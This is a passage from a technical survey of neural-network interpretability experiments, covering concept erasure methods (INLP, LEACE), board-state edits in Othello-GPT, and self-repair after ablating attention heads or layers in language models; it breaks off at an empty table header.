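The companion paper applies the same ideas to facts about an agent's surroundings. In one experiment, a "parent" agent has to find a stationary "child" on a 5×5 grid, where each cell contains an obstacle with a probability of 10%. The property S is the presence or absence of obstacles in the eight cells around the parent. Each half of the parent's 128-number hidden state carried about 0.7 nats of information about these obstacles, and the whole carried 0.8, so

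R = 0.7 + 0.7 − 0.8 = 0.6 nats

Tucker and colleagues overstate this result when they consider it proof that the agent encodes obstacles redundantly. The check that worked for BERT fails here, because eight independent cells, each with a 10% chance of an obstacle, have an entropy of about 2.6 nats. The whole state could therefore actually carry more than the 1.4 nats of the two halves combined. The estimate of 0.6 nats is still good evidence of shared information, but only if the estimator was about equally accurate for the halves and the whole.

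The experimenters also hid the obstacles from the parent, which made about half the episodes end in a collision. When they used probes to write the obstacles' true positions into its hidden state, it succeeded more often, so the agent evidently responds to the encoded obstacles. Dropout rates between 0.5 and 0.8 often worked better than no dropout.

However, an ordinary probe can still work when a representation is redundant. In a simulated road junction, the researchers found positive redundancy for whether another car was near the intersection. After they blinded one of two cars, 86% of trials ended without a crash. Edits raised the median crash-free rate to over 99%, with no significant difference between probes that used dropout rates of 0 and 0.8.

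### Removing every direction a probe can find

Dropout probes were designed for edits. For removals, the usual precaution is to keep projecting out directions until linear probes fail, as amnesic probing does. *Null It Out* (2020) introduced this procedure as iterative nullspace projection (INLP). The result is a product of projections,

P = P_m · … · P₁ · P₀

where each factor deletes the directions that one probe used.

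In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) used INLP to remove a property from BERT's final embeddings and measured how well the model could still predict words. As usual, one control removed the same number of random directions. A second control gave the property back as an explicit label and retrained the prediction step. If accuracy doesn't recover then, the removal has also destroyed other information.

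Removing coarse parts of speech, such as noun and verb, lowered word-prediction accuracy from 94.1% to 61.9%, compared with 89.7% after random removal. The result for grammatical dependencies was harder to interpret because INLP deleted 738 of the 768 directions. Accuracy dropped to 7.1%, but removing as many random directions already reduced it to 12.3%. Removing information about where phrases start did not harm word prediction, although a probe had predicted phrase starts with 85% accuracy. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may process phrase boundaries in earlier layers and no longer need them at the end.

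In Jiang's experiments, removing only one direction would have made representations look unused, although removing many showed that the networks relied on them. The main experiments use small four-layer networks that track a running state, such as whether the number of ones so far is odd or even (parity). Jiang projected out a probe's direction and then trained a new probe on what remained. In 58 of 60 runs, the new probe's accuracy was within 0.02 of the original. Removing one direction reduced the networks' above-chance accuracy by at most 4.9% on parity and on a task that involves composing permutations. When Jiang removed all the directions that INLP found, up to 100, the average reduction was between 78% and 98% in nine of ten combinations of task and architecture. Removing the same number of random directions lowered above-chance accuracy by at most 3.9%.

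In one run on a Mamba network (an architecture that updates a running state instead of using attention), INLP removed 23 directions. A new probe then scored 0.514 on parity, where guessing gives 0.5, but the network still solved the task. The information may have survived in a form that linear probes can't read. But the removal was at the last of the four layers, where little computation is left to decode such a form, so a flaw in the probe is also plausible.

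### What LEACE guarantees at one layer

The number of directions that INLP removes is a poor guide to how many copies of a property a network holds. Jiang uses the count in something like this way when saying that pretrained networks with 768 channels hold parity "far more redundantly" than networks with 128. *LEACE* (2023) proves that no linear classifier can beat a constant guess about a property if and only if the average activation is the same for every value of the property. For a property with two values, like parity, one projection that removes the direction between the two averages is enough to make them equal. INLP usually needs more because its classifiers point in somewhat different directions from the line between the averages, so each projection leaves part of the difference in place.

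LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, makes the averages equal while changing the activations as little as possible. For an activation x with mean μ, it computes

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

W rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction, P picks out the directions that correlate with the property, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. Erasing a property with k values requires removing at most k − 1 directions. A square in Othello can be empty, mine or yours, so erasing its state requires removing at most two.

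*LEACE* repeated amnesic probing with 18 part-of-speech tags, one layer at a time. Twenty rounds of INLP removed 360 dimensions and still left the tags partly readable, whereas the LEACE method removed 17 dimensions. INLP did the most damage at layer 6, while LEACE had only mild effects until layer 8 and its largest effect at layer 11. Elazar and colleagues had also found the largest effect for coarse tags at layer 11 after subtracting the damage from random removal, so much of INLP's damage at layer 6 was probably unrelated to parts of speech.

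Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer repeated the final-layer experiment with INLP, LEACE and mean projection in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025). Mean projection is a simpler method that projects out the differences between class averages. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) had already found that one mean projection hides gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and disturbs the remaining space less. The table gives BERT's word-prediction accuracy in percent, which was 94.12 before any removal.

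| What the experimenters removed | Dependencies | Fine parts of speech | Coarse parts of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property, by INLP | 8.74 | 14.60 | 72.95 |
| As many random directions | 4.67 | 4.86 | 90.21 |
| Property, by mean projection | 79.49 | 65.39 | 86.87 |
| As many random directions | 93.98 | 93.85 | 94.05 |
| Property, by LEACE | 86.82 | 70.96 | 90.18 |
| As many random directions | 93.71 | 94.01 | 93.95 |

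For two of the three properties, removing random directions did more damage than removing the property with INLP. By the rules of amnesic probing, there would then be no evidence that BERT uses those two properties. With the more precise methods, removing the property always did more damage than random removal. So a removal method that is too destructive can also produce a false negative, because the random control does enough damage to hide the effect of removing the property.

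LEACE also reduces accuracy much less than INLP does. This is partly because INLP does more damage to other information: when Dobrzeniecka and colleagues restored the dependency labels, accuracy returned to about 97% after LEACE but only to 87% after INLP. LEACE may also reduce accuracy less because it leaves more of the property in forms that linear classifiers can't detect.

### What survives an erasure

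LEACE's guarantee covers only linear classifiers. Suppose a network stores 0 when a square is empty and either +1 or −1, equally often, when it is occupied. The average is 0 in both cases, so LEACE leaves the activations unchanged. But the absolute value still shows whether the square is occupied, and an MLP can compute it easily. A later layer could then use a representation that the experimenter believes has been removed.

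Elazar and colleagues found that removed information often reappears. They removed coarse parts of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers and trained new probes on the layers after it. These probes scored only 6 to 13 percentage points below their usual accuracy. When the researchers removed the same information from one of the later layers, the gap was 17 to 46 points. The layers after the removal may have decoded a nonlinear remnant, or they may have recomputed the part of speech from the word's identity, which was still available. The second explanation fits a further experiment in which the researchers hid the word itself from the model. When they then removed the part of speech from the second layer, probes on the layers after it reached only 33% to 42% accuracy.

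Research since 2025 has not found a complete remedy. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) introduces a method meant to remove nonlinear traces too, but the property becomes harder to recover only as the method keeps fewer dimensions, so more thorough removal also discards other information. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) likewise reports that, in controlled tests, existing methods either left significant information about the property or destroyed everything useful in the representation. *LEACE* conjectures that no method can block every nonlinear reader without such damage unless one knows in detail how the data were generated.

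An eraser can also miss a copy stored in a part of the network it doesn't edit. *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (2026) studies methods that delete knowledge from a model's weights and finds that they focus on MLPs without addressing what the token embeddings (the vectors that represent the model's input tokens) encode about the same concept. Also editing these embeddings reduced the accuracy that models regained through retraining by up to 33%. The earlier methods had therefore left usable information behind, although the models may not have been using it before retraining.

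The same caution applies to Jiang's check, which trains a new probe after the removal. If the new probe succeeds, the removal was incomplete. But the network's later layers may be unable to read what is left because, unlike the probe, they were not trained on the altered activations.

### Measuring how good a removal is

Canby and colleagues do not retrain their scoring probes, which they call "validation probes", after an intervention. Let P̂ be the probabilities that such a probe assigns to the k possible values of a property after a removal. If nothing is left of the property, they reason, the probe should consider all values equally likely. Completeness measures how close it comes to this:

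completeness = 1 − (k / (k − 1)) · d(P̂, uniform)

Here d is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. For an edit, the target is a probability of 1 for the new value, and completeness is 1 − d. Selectivity compares a validation probe's probabilities for a different property before and after the intervention, and equals 1 if they don't change. Reliability is the harmonic mean of completeness and selectivity, which is low if either is low.

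In their experiment, the targeted property was the number of a sentence's subject, singular or plural, and the other property was the number of the noun just before the verb. These are the scores for four methods in BERT's final layer, each at its most reliable setting:

| Method | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP (linear removal) | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE (linear removal) | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |
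| AlterRep (linear edit) | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM (edit through a nonlinear probe) | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |

A completeness of 0.33 means that the validation probe still gave one of the two numbers a probability of about 0.83 on average. Because the probe is reacting to unfamiliar activations, it may favor the wrong number, so 0.33 does not measure the share of the property that INLP removed.

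The comparison between layers doesn't depend on removals in this way. Edits through nonlinear probes were the most reliable in layers 1 to 9, and the linear edit was in layers 10 to 12. Canby and colleagues suggest that BERT may encode the property less linearly in its earlier layers. If so, linear removals in early and middle layers are especially likely to leave a usable copy.

### Which copy does the network use?

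One objection to dropout probes is that a probe that reads every copy also edits copies the network doesn't use. Tucker and colleagues accept this as part of the design, because a probe that reads every informative number must also read the ones the network uses. A change in the output then shows that the network responds to at least one of the edited copies, but not which one. This refutes the claim that the network doesn't use its record of the board, but it doesn't show that a particular direction is the record it uses.

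Even the weaker conclusion depends on the edit acting through a route the network normally uses. As Jiang notes, Makelov and colleagues showed in 2024 that an intervention can change the output as if it had altered a feature while actually working through a normally dormant parallel pathway.

Editing one part of the embedding at a time could narrow down which copy matters. But if the network reads both halves and either is sufficient, as in the copy version of the toy network, changing one half won't change the output. The experimenter would have to compare each partial edit with an edit of both halves. If editing the whole embedding also changes nothing, the network may still be reading a copy at another layer or token position.

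## What happens when a board state is changed at one layer only?

In Othello-GPT, copies of the board record at other layers and token positions can interfere with experiments. When researchers change the record of one disc at a single layer, the next layer sometimes changes it back, and the predicted moves may still fit the real board. When they repeat the change at several layers, the predicted moves fit the altered board almost perfectly. An experimenter who edits only one layer could therefore wrongly conclude that the network doesn't use its record of the board.

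### Editing one disc

Li and colleagues edited the activations at a single token position, that of the latest move, because the network predicts the next move from there. Their probe read a board from the vector x at this position. They chose a target board B′ that differed from it in one square, and changed x by the same kind of gradient steps that Tucker and colleagues used. The full procedure repeats this edit:

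1. Run the network up to a starting layer and edit x until the probe reports B′.
2. Let the next layer compute its output from the edited vector.
3. Edit that output in the same way, and continue through layer 8.
4. Take the predicted moves from the final layer.

Li and colleagues expected an edit at one layer to be too weak. Attention in each layer draws on earlier token positions as well as the latest one, and the edit leaves the earlier positions unchanged. Later layers would therefore mix information about the real game with the edited board.

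They tested the procedure on 1,000 target boards that legal play can reach and 1,000 that it cannot. For a target board with N legal moves, they compared those moves with the network's N highest-scoring squares. The error was the number of illegal squares on the network's list plus the number of legal squares missing from it. With edits from layer 4 onwards, the average error was 0.12 for the reachable boards and 0.06 for the unreachable ones. Without edits, it was 2.68 and 2.59.

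The network's list and the list of legal squares both have N squares, so each illegal square on the network's list takes the place of a legal one and produces two errors. An average of 0.12 errors therefore means 0.06 illegal squares per board, so the network's list was perfect for at least 94% of the boards. Memorised games can't explain the result for unreachable boards, because no training game contains those boards.

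Comparing whole lists of moves also avoids mistaking a correct prediction for a failed edit. A move in Othello may trap discs along several lines at once, so it can stay legal after a disc on one of them is changed. The network should then still predict the move, even if the edit worked.

### A disc that changes back

In one game described in an appendix to the same study, Li and colleagues changed the colour of the disc on C4 after layer 5, and the probe confirmed the change. After layer 6, the probe again showed the original colour. When they repeated the edit there and at the later layers, the network stopped restoring the original colour. This is only one game, so it doesn't show how often an edit made at one layer is undone by the next.

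The layer where editing starts also matters. Li and colleagues explain that edits in the earliest layers disturb activations that don't yet encode the board reliably. Edits in only the deepest layers change the board that the probe decodes, but they leave too few layers to compute the new legal moves, so the predictions still fit the old board.

An edit at one layer can leave the output unchanged for two reasons. Later layers may restore the true board state if the edit comes too early. If it comes too late, the edit persists, but the network has already used the original board state to compute its moves. Probing the layers after the edit distinguishes these cases, because the altered colour disappears when later layers restore the board and persists when the edit came too late.

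### Linear edits at every layer

In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) replaced the gradient steps with a single addition per layer. Their linear probe has separate directions for "mine", "yours" and "empty" on each square. They pushed the residual stream at every layer towards "mine" to turn an opponent's disc into one of the mover's own, or towards "empty" to erase a disc.

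| Edit | Error without the edit | Error after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Change a disc's colour, by gradient steps | 2.723 | 0.12 |
| Change a disc's colour, by adding a direction | 2.723 | 0.10 |
| Erase a disc, by gradient steps | 2.73 | 0.11 |
| Erase a disc, by adding a direction | 2.73 | 0.02 |

The simple addition worked at least as well as the gradient steps. Erasing a disc is especially unlike anything in the training games, since an occupied square never becomes empty again.

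These results came from editing every layer. In an appendix, Nanda and colleagues varied which layers they edited and found that the predictions changed only when they edited enough layers. They hypothesize that the residual stream may still contain information from earlier layers that the network uses despite the edit, or that the network may repair itself afterward, as language models do in the Hydra effect.

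Nanda and colleagues also found that Othello-GPT linearly encodes which discs the latest move captured. They subtracted the direction that marks a disc as captured and again checked whether the predictions suited the board with that disc changed. The average error fell from 1.686 to 0.486. So the network has at least two linear records that bear on the colour of a recently captured disc, and editing one doesn't necessarily change the other. The capture record could help to restore an edited colour, but they did not test this.

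### Where a single edit is enough

A single edit can nevertheless work. Before the joint paper, Nanda, in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, reversed the mine-or-yours coordinate of one square after layer 4 and left all later layers alone. He writes that this "just worked". He also calls it the weakest part of his investigation, because it needed some tuning, remained imperfect and rested on individual cases. (His layer 4 may be the fifth layer, since the later paper counts from zero.)

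In a student research report, *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations*, Baldwin (2024) got similar results with a network trained on 5 million games. In one example, he changed two discs at layer 4, and the network's predictions matched the new board almost perfectly. In another, he changed the corner disc on A1, which should not have affected any legal move. But the probe's directions for A1 and B2 overlap, so the edit also changed B2, and the network gave the legal move B4 a low probability. An edit can therefore count as a failure even when the network's predictions match the board it now encodes, because that is not the board the experimenter intended.

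Baldwin also used the inverse of the probe to construct an activation vector from the board of a different game, then replaced the whole residual stream vector with it after one layer. Across roughly 28,000 such replacements, the network gave the least probability to illegal moves when the replacement came after layer 4 or 5. Replacements in earlier layers mostly reverted to the true board, while those in later layers lacked information that the network needs to work out legal moves. The best layers to edit therefore came before layer 6, where probe accuracy peaked.

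Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, measured single-layer edits differently. They chose two possible next moves in a game, gave the network the game with the second move, and changed the activations at one layer so that the probe read the board as it would be after the first. If the edit worked, the network's logits should resemble those it produces when the first move was actually played. Averaged over 50 games, edits worked mostly in the middle layers and early in the game. Edits in the last two layers had no visible effect, although the probe read the board there with 99.5% accuracy.

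Hazineh and colleagues also edited smaller networks. A network with four layers and one attention head gave results similar to those of the full eight-layer network, but edits to a one-layer network had no effect. In a one-layer network, a record of the board in the layer's output can influence the prediction only through the final matrix. The result therefore shows only that the final matrix doesn't rely on that record, much as it doesn't in the last layer of the larger network. Hazineh and colleagues conclude more broadly that shallow networks encode the board without using it, but the MLP inside the single layer could have used information about the board before the edit.

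### What restores the old colour?

Nanda and colleagues offer two explanations, which predict different behaviour in later layers. If information survives elsewhere, later layers may bring back the old colour through their usual contributions. If the network actively responds, its later layers do something different because of the edit, and only this counts as self-repair.

A simple calculation shows that the return of the old colour doesn't settle whether the network repaired the edit. Let c be the position of the residual stream along the direction that separates "mine" from "yours" on one square, with positive values meaning "mine". Suppose that c is 4 after layer 5 and that layer 6 always adds 1, whatever the experimenter does.

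| Change after layer 5 | c after the change | c after layer 6 | Colour after layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 5 | mine |
| Removal | 0 | 1 | mine |
| Weak edit | −0.5 | 0.5 | mine |
| Strong edit | −4 | −3 | yours |

The weak edit works at first, since c is negative, but layer 6 then reverses it by adding the same output it would have added without the edit. Gradient steps that stop as soon as the probe's prediction changes to the new colour could easily produce such a weak edit. This may partly explain why Li and colleagues needed repeated edits, whereas Nanda and Baldwin sometimes needed only one after tuning its strength.

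The removal in the table is even easier to reverse than an edit. To reverse an edit, the surviving information has to outweigh the altered value. A removal leaves no opposing value, so even a small contribution from a later layer can restore the correct colour. A board representation could therefore pass a single-layer editing test but fail a single-layer removal test in the same network.

Most of the evidence favours surviving information, and some of it points to the earlier token positions in particular. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) attributes the weaker effect of single-layer edits to information about the real game that passes from these unedited positions into later layers. Baldwin's replacements support this explanation. He overwrote the whole vector, including everything earlier layers had written into it, and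 the true board still came back. The information must have come from other positions through attention, because this architecture has no other route.

Baldwin's edits to the turn show the same computation. Othello-GPT also encodes whose turn it is, which determines whether a black disc counts as "mine" or "yours". When he reversed the encoded turn after layer 1, the probed board did not change at once, but the following layers built a new one from the other player's point of view, with a few mistakes. Even after an edit at layer 3, the network produced a fairly coherent board, so the later layers must still be working out disc colours rather than just copying a finished board.

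Hazineh and colleagues found that many attention heads attend only to the mover's own past moves or only to the opponent's, which fits this explanation. These heads make up nearly all heads in layers 3 and 4 and about 87% in layers 5 and 6, but only about 22% in layer 7. If they help compute the colours, restoration should be strong in the early and middle layers and weaken towards the end. The restored disc in layer 6 is consistent with this. The success of Baldwin's replacements after layers 4 and 5 is too, provided the replacements were strong enough to outweigh the remaining contributions.

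An active response remains possible. Nanda noticed that the final MLP lowered the logit of a particular move, and did so less when he replaced certain activations inside the network. This MLP looks like a counterweight in the sense used above. He suspects that training the network with dropout encouraged such redundancy. But he calls the evidence suggestive, and it concerns the logit of a move, so it doesn't explain how the record of a disc regains its old colour.

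### An experiment that would separate the explanations

To measure a response, an experimenter would have to compare what later layers do with and without the edit. Let a be the amount that a later component adds along the direction for the edited square in the intact network, and let a′ be the amount it adds after the edit. The component's response is then

r = a′ − a

If r is close to zero, the component is making its usual contribution. If r points towards the old colour, it is pushing back. The experiment could proceed as follows:

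1. Record a for every attention head and MLP after the layer to be edited.
2. Change one disc at that layer only, and record a′.
3. Repeat this with edits of different strengths.
4. Check how much of the restoration remains when later components make only their usual contributions a.

If surviving information is the explanation, r should stay near zero and a strong enough edit should persist. If the network is actively responding, r should oppose the edit and probably grow with it. Small changes are likely in either case, because an edit alters the normalisation and can alter where attention heads attend. Very strong edits are hard to interpret because they produce activations unlike those the network normally processes.

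If r is near zero, the next step would be to find where the usual contributions come from. One could delete the square's direction from what the later attention heads write and see whether the old colour still returns, then do the same for the MLPs. Only the heads can bring in information from earlier positions, but an MLP can process what a head has just brought in.

### Editing every position at one layer

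Li, Viégas and Wattenberg call the activations at all token positions after one layer a cut-off between input and output, because together they determine everything the network does afterwards. A complete single-layer edit would therefore have to cover all positions. Editing only the latest position leaves most of the cut-off unchanged. The paper suggests that someone might invent a technique for editing all positions at a single layer, and that this could work as well as repeated edits.

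It is not obvious what such an edit should write at earlier positions. Each one holds information about the game at that point, and changing one disc on the current board doesn't determine how the earlier boards should change. If legal play can't reach the edited board, no consistent history exists. Copying all activations from another game would avoid this problem but prove very little, because the network would produce the other game's output whichever activations it used.

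*MetaOthello* reports an experiment that comes close to changing a board state at one layer only. One of its networks learned both ordinary Othello and a version with the tokens for the squares scrambled. The researchers used paired activations to estimate a single rotation that turns the activations for an ordinary game into those for its scrambled counterpart. They gave the network ordinary games, applied the rotation after one layer, and scored its predictions for the scrambled game, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing. The score was −2.9 without the rotation, but applying it after any one of the first seven layers brought the score close to that of a network running normally.

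The researchers scored predictions throughout each game, so they presumably rotated the activations at every position. If so, no unedited position remained to restore the original version, and changing one layer was enough. However, the rotation changed the names of all squares at once rather than the colour of one disc. When applied after layer 8, it worked well for the first prediction but worse as the game went on. *MetaOthello* explains that a change there can only relabel the output, because no layers remain to process it.

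### Does editing many layers just steer the output?

One objection to repeated edits is that they force the output instead of changing the board representation the network computes from. Adding a vector at every layer includes adding it just before the final matrix, where it might directly raise the scores of some moves. The predictions would then match the altered board even though no layer had used the board representation.

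For edits that add a fixed direction, a calculation makes this unlikely. Let u be the row of the final matrix that gives the logit of a move, x the final residual stream vector, w the direction for the edited disc and γ the strength of the edit. If one ignores normalisation, adding γw at the end changes the logit from

u · x to u · x + γ(u · w)

The added term is the same in every game, but the moves that become legal when E6 changes colour depend on the discs around it. A constant shift could not produce an average error of 0.10 across 1,000 positions, so some part of the network must combine the altered disc with the rest of the board.

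Two further results support the same conclusion. Li and colleagues and Hazineh and colleagues both found that editing only the last layers barely affects the predictions, so direct effects on the output can't explain why repeated edits succeed. Editing a single middle layer also sometimes works, even though several layers still separate the edit from the output.

The objection is still right that repeated edits can't show which layer the network normally reads the board from, because they change the board representation at every layer. They also repeatedly suppress any competing information, so their success doesn't show how strong that information was. *MetaOthello* also edits board states at all eight layers, and acknowledges in a footnote that this may intervene too much. It leaves single-layer ablations and possible compensation as open questions.

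### The right layer depends on the task

*MetaOthello* tests single-layer changes to the network's representation of which game is being played, rather than of the board state. In a variant of Othello called NoMidFlip, a move flips only the two outermost trapped discs. Many sequences of moves are legal in both games but lead to different boards. The researchers trained a network on a mixture of the two games, then changed the activations at one layer by adding a direction that separates the games. This shifted the predictions towards NoMidFlip at layer 5 but had little effect at layers 1 to 4 and 6 to 8.

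A second network learned both ordinary Othello and DelFlank, a variant in which moves delete trapped discs and the rules for legal moves differ. This network showed the reverse pattern, with strong effects at layers 2 and 3 and essentially none at layer 5. Someone who tested only layer 5 would therefore conclude that only the first network uses its record of which game is being played.

The researchers also set components of the first network to zero to find where the record comes from, and the layer 4 MLP contributed most. Its output mainly concerns squares that differ between the two games. This may explain why edits to the game's identity at earlier layers have so little effect, since the network computes most of that information later.

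Ablating the components that distinguish the games lowered the total probability of valid moves only from 0.999 to 0.964, but it raised the probability of moves that are valid only in the wrong game more than a hundredfold, from 0.0001 to 0.0115. Most positions don't require the network to know which game it is playing, so an overall measure of performance largely hides the role of these components.

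Board edits also work in chess. *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (2024) describes an experiment that deletes a piece from the network's internal board when the network is about to move it, then samples further moves. The list of past moves stays the same. Without the edit, only 41% of the sampled moves were legal on the altered board, typically because the network still moved the deleted piece. With the edit, 92% were legal. The network evidently responds to its record of the piece. The remaining 8% of illegal moves could reflect restoration, but they could equally reflect an imprecise edit or ordinary mistakes.

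### A second route to legal moves in the endgame

Removing the board representation completely might still leave some predictions intact if the network has another way to find legal moves. Nanda and colleagues found signs that Othello-GPT does. For each position, they looked for the earliest layer at which their probe read all 64 squares correctly, and the earliest layer at which the network's predicted moves were all correct. To get the predictions at each layer, they applied the network's final matrix to the activations after that layer, which shows what moves the network would predict if it stopped there.

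If the network computes the board first and then the moves from it, the board should become readable no later than the moves. From about move 30, however, the correct moves were sometimes readable at an earlier layer than the correct board, and this became more frequent as the game went on.

The network sometimes found the legal moves before it had computed the board, even when Nanda and colleagues required only 90% of the squares or, in a separate check, only the smallest set of squares that makes those moves legal. They relaxed the requirement because the network may not need the entire board to find the legal moves.

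They suggest that the network contains several circuits (sets of components that carry out a computation together), including simpler ones for the endgame. Few squares are empty by then, and an empty square is more likely to be a legal move, so a rule that combines emptiness with a few facts about the surrounding squares might be good enough. The probe could tell empty from occupied squares in Othello-GPT with 98.9% accuracy as early as the first layer, after its attention heads and before its MLP.

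The network still uses the board in the endgame, when a simpler rule might be enough. When Nanda and colleagues edited 1,000 positions after move 30, the average error was 0.112, compared with 1.988 without an edit. This shows that the predictions respond strongly to the colours of discs at that stage.

Hazineh and colleagues found that single-layer edits had less effect late in the game, and suggest that the network might then rely only on surface statistics. "Only" is too strong, because Nanda and colleagues' edits succeeded. Single-layer edits may fail late in the game because other layers or positions restore the board, or because a simpler circuit supplies the same moves. The measures also differ, and two alternative moves may affect the network's logits less when few legal squares remain.

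The endgame edits don't prove that two separate routes exist. Nanda and colleagues also consider that the network may make a rough prediction in early layers and refine it later using the board. They edited every layer, so they may have changed the simpler rule's inputs along with the full board. Probe accuracy also falls late in the game, and they don't know whether the network computes the board less precisely because another circuit suffices, or learned another circuit because computing the board is difficult.

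Removing information about disc colours at all layers and positions, while keeping information about which squares are empty, would test more directly whether a simpler rule can take over. If it can, legal-move predictions should fail in the middle of the game but stay partly accurate near the end. The test would have to focus on empty squares that are not legal moves, because a network that predicted every empty square as legal could score well on many endgame positions.

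## How much do other components compensate when an attention head or layer is removed?

The board experiments don't show how strongly later components respond when an encoded fact is removed. Researchers have measured this kind of response in language models since 2022, but by removing attention heads and whole layers instead of encoded facts. The compensation they found ranges from almost none to more than the entire loss.

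### Backup heads in GPT-2 small

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) reported the first clear case of such compensation in *Interpretability in the Wild*. They studied how GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, continues a text like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The next word should be "Mary", the name that occurs only once. They call this task indirect object identification (IOI) and measured performance as the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the repeated name. Over 100,000 sentences, this difference averaged 3.56, and the model preferred the correct name in 99.3% of them.

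Three heads in the later layers directly raise this score the most. Wang and colleagues call them name movers because they attend from the end of the sentence to an earlier name, usually "Mary", and copy it into the prediction. Before this step, some other heads detect that "John" has occurred twice, and others use that signal to turn the name movers' attention away from "John".

Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers at once to check whether they had missed any heads of the same kind. They replaced each head's output with its average over sentences that had the same structure but three unrelated names. The averaged output still indicated that a name belonged in the gap, but not which one. The score fell by only 5%, or about 0.18.

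They then searched the damaged network for heads that affected the answer directly, using the method that had first led them to the name movers:

1. Run the network on an IOI sentence and on a version with other names.
2. Replace one head's output with its output from the second sentence, but only along the direct path to the logits.
3. Record how much the score falls, and repeat this for every head.

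This time Wang and colleagues found new heads. They named the eight with the largest effect backup name movers. In the intact network, four behaved much like ordinary name movers, two copied both names equally, one favoured the first "John", and one seemed to copy the subjects of clauses.

These heads act as backups on this task, but Rushing and Nanda (2024) point out in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* that they sometimes move names in ordinary text even when nothing is ablated. A component can therefore seem inactive on one set of prompts but contribute regularly on another.

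The size of the drop depends on the set-up. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed the same three heads and found that a score of 2.57 fell by 0.28, or about 11%. Both percentages give the loss as a share of the whole score. We would also need to measure the name movers' contribution to work out how much of it the other components replaced.

### The Hydra effect in a larger model

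McGrath and colleagues made this comparison for whole layers. They gave a 32-layer, 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of" (baseball). They ablated one attention or MLP layer at a time by replacing its output with its output from 15 other prompts, and recorded the logit of the intact model's top-ranked token.

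If ablation measured importance well, layers with a large direct effect should also have a large total effect. McGrath and colleagues found only a weak correlation between the two except in the late layers. To see what came between them, they compared each later layer's direct effect before and after the ablation and added up the changes:

compensation = Σ (direct effect after ablation − direct effect before ablation)

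The sum runs over all attention and MLP layers after the ablated one. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute much more to the leading token than before, while the contributions of the other attention layers hardly changed. This compensation is called the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when one was cut off.

The late MLPs responded differently. In the intact model, many of them lower the logit of the leading token. When an attention layer that had promoted this token was removed, they lowered it less. Together, the two responses were strongest at the middle layers, where they restored about 70% of the lost logit. At that rate, removing a layer that adds 3 to the token's logit would lower that logit by only 0.9.

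Compensation was most predictable at layer 23, where a linear fit of compensation against direct effect explained 92% of the variance. The slope of the fit was below 1 at every layer after the thirteenth, so on average the network restored only part of the loss, and the 92% shouldn't be read as the fraction restored. Attention's share of the compensation shrank with depth, and at layer 23 the MLPs produced almost all of it.

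Networks can compensate without having been trained with dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training. Wang and colleagues had suggested that GPT-2 compensates because it learned to cope without the parts that dropout switched off, but the Chinchilla model also compensated, and it was trained without dropout. McGrath and colleagues consider the hypothesis disproved. This goes slightly too far, because dropout could still strengthen compensation in networks trained with it, as Nanda suspects for Othello-GPT.

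### Single heads on ordinary text

Both studies used narrow sets of prompts, and removing a whole layer is a drastic change. Rushing and Nanda instead ablated one head at a time on ordinary text from The Pile, a large training corpus, with up to a million tokens per model. They tested models from the Pythia and GPT-2 families and Llama-7B, and replaced each head's output with its output on unrelated text. They define

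self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE

where Δlogit is the change in the logit of the correct next token and ΔDE is the change in the ablated head's direct effect on that logit. Unrelated text usually leaves the head with a direct effect near zero, so ΔDE is roughly the original direct effect with a minus sign.

Take a head that contributes 0.5 logits to the correct token. If ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, then

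self-repair = −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3

and the rest of the network has made up 60% of the loss. The table applies the formula to other possible outcomes for the same head.

| Change in the logit | Self-repair | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| −0.7 | −0.2 | Later components also do worse without the head |
| −0.5 | 0 | No repair |
| −0.2 | 0.3 | Partial repair |
| 0 | 0.5 | Complete repair |
| +0.1 | 0.6 | The network overshoots |

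A head usually matters on only a small share of tokens, so for each head, Rushing and Nanda averaged self-repair over the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest. Including the many tokens where the head does almost nothing would have obscured the result.

Many heads in the later layers of every model showed self-repair on average, but it was usually incomplete, so ablating them still had a small, measurable effect. Self-repair also varied widely between tokens, even for a single head. When one head in Pythia-410M was ablated, the rest of the network compensated for almost none of the loss on some tokens. On others it compensated for more than the whole loss, so the correct token's logit rose. For some heads with a substantial direct effect, the size of that effect barely predicted the result of ablation.

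Rushing and Nanda give no overall percentage for self-repair, because percentages are unreliable when many direct effects are tiny. If a head contributes 0.01 logits and later components add 0.1 after it is removed, the repair is 1,000%, and a few such cases can dominate an average. It is safer to average the contributions and the losses separately, then divide one by the other.

### Does compensation grow with model size?

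In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) studied the IOI task in six Pythia models trained on the same data in the same order. They looked for heads that retrieve names from earlier in the sentence and set the outputs of the strongest ones to zero. The same number of heads contributes different amounts in different models, so they chose ablations that removed about 0.8 logits of direct contribution from each model.

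The table shows the results on 2,000 new prompts. A negative fall means the score rose. The last column is the difference between the first two numbers, divided by the contribution removed.

| Model | Contribution removed | Fall in the score | Share repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
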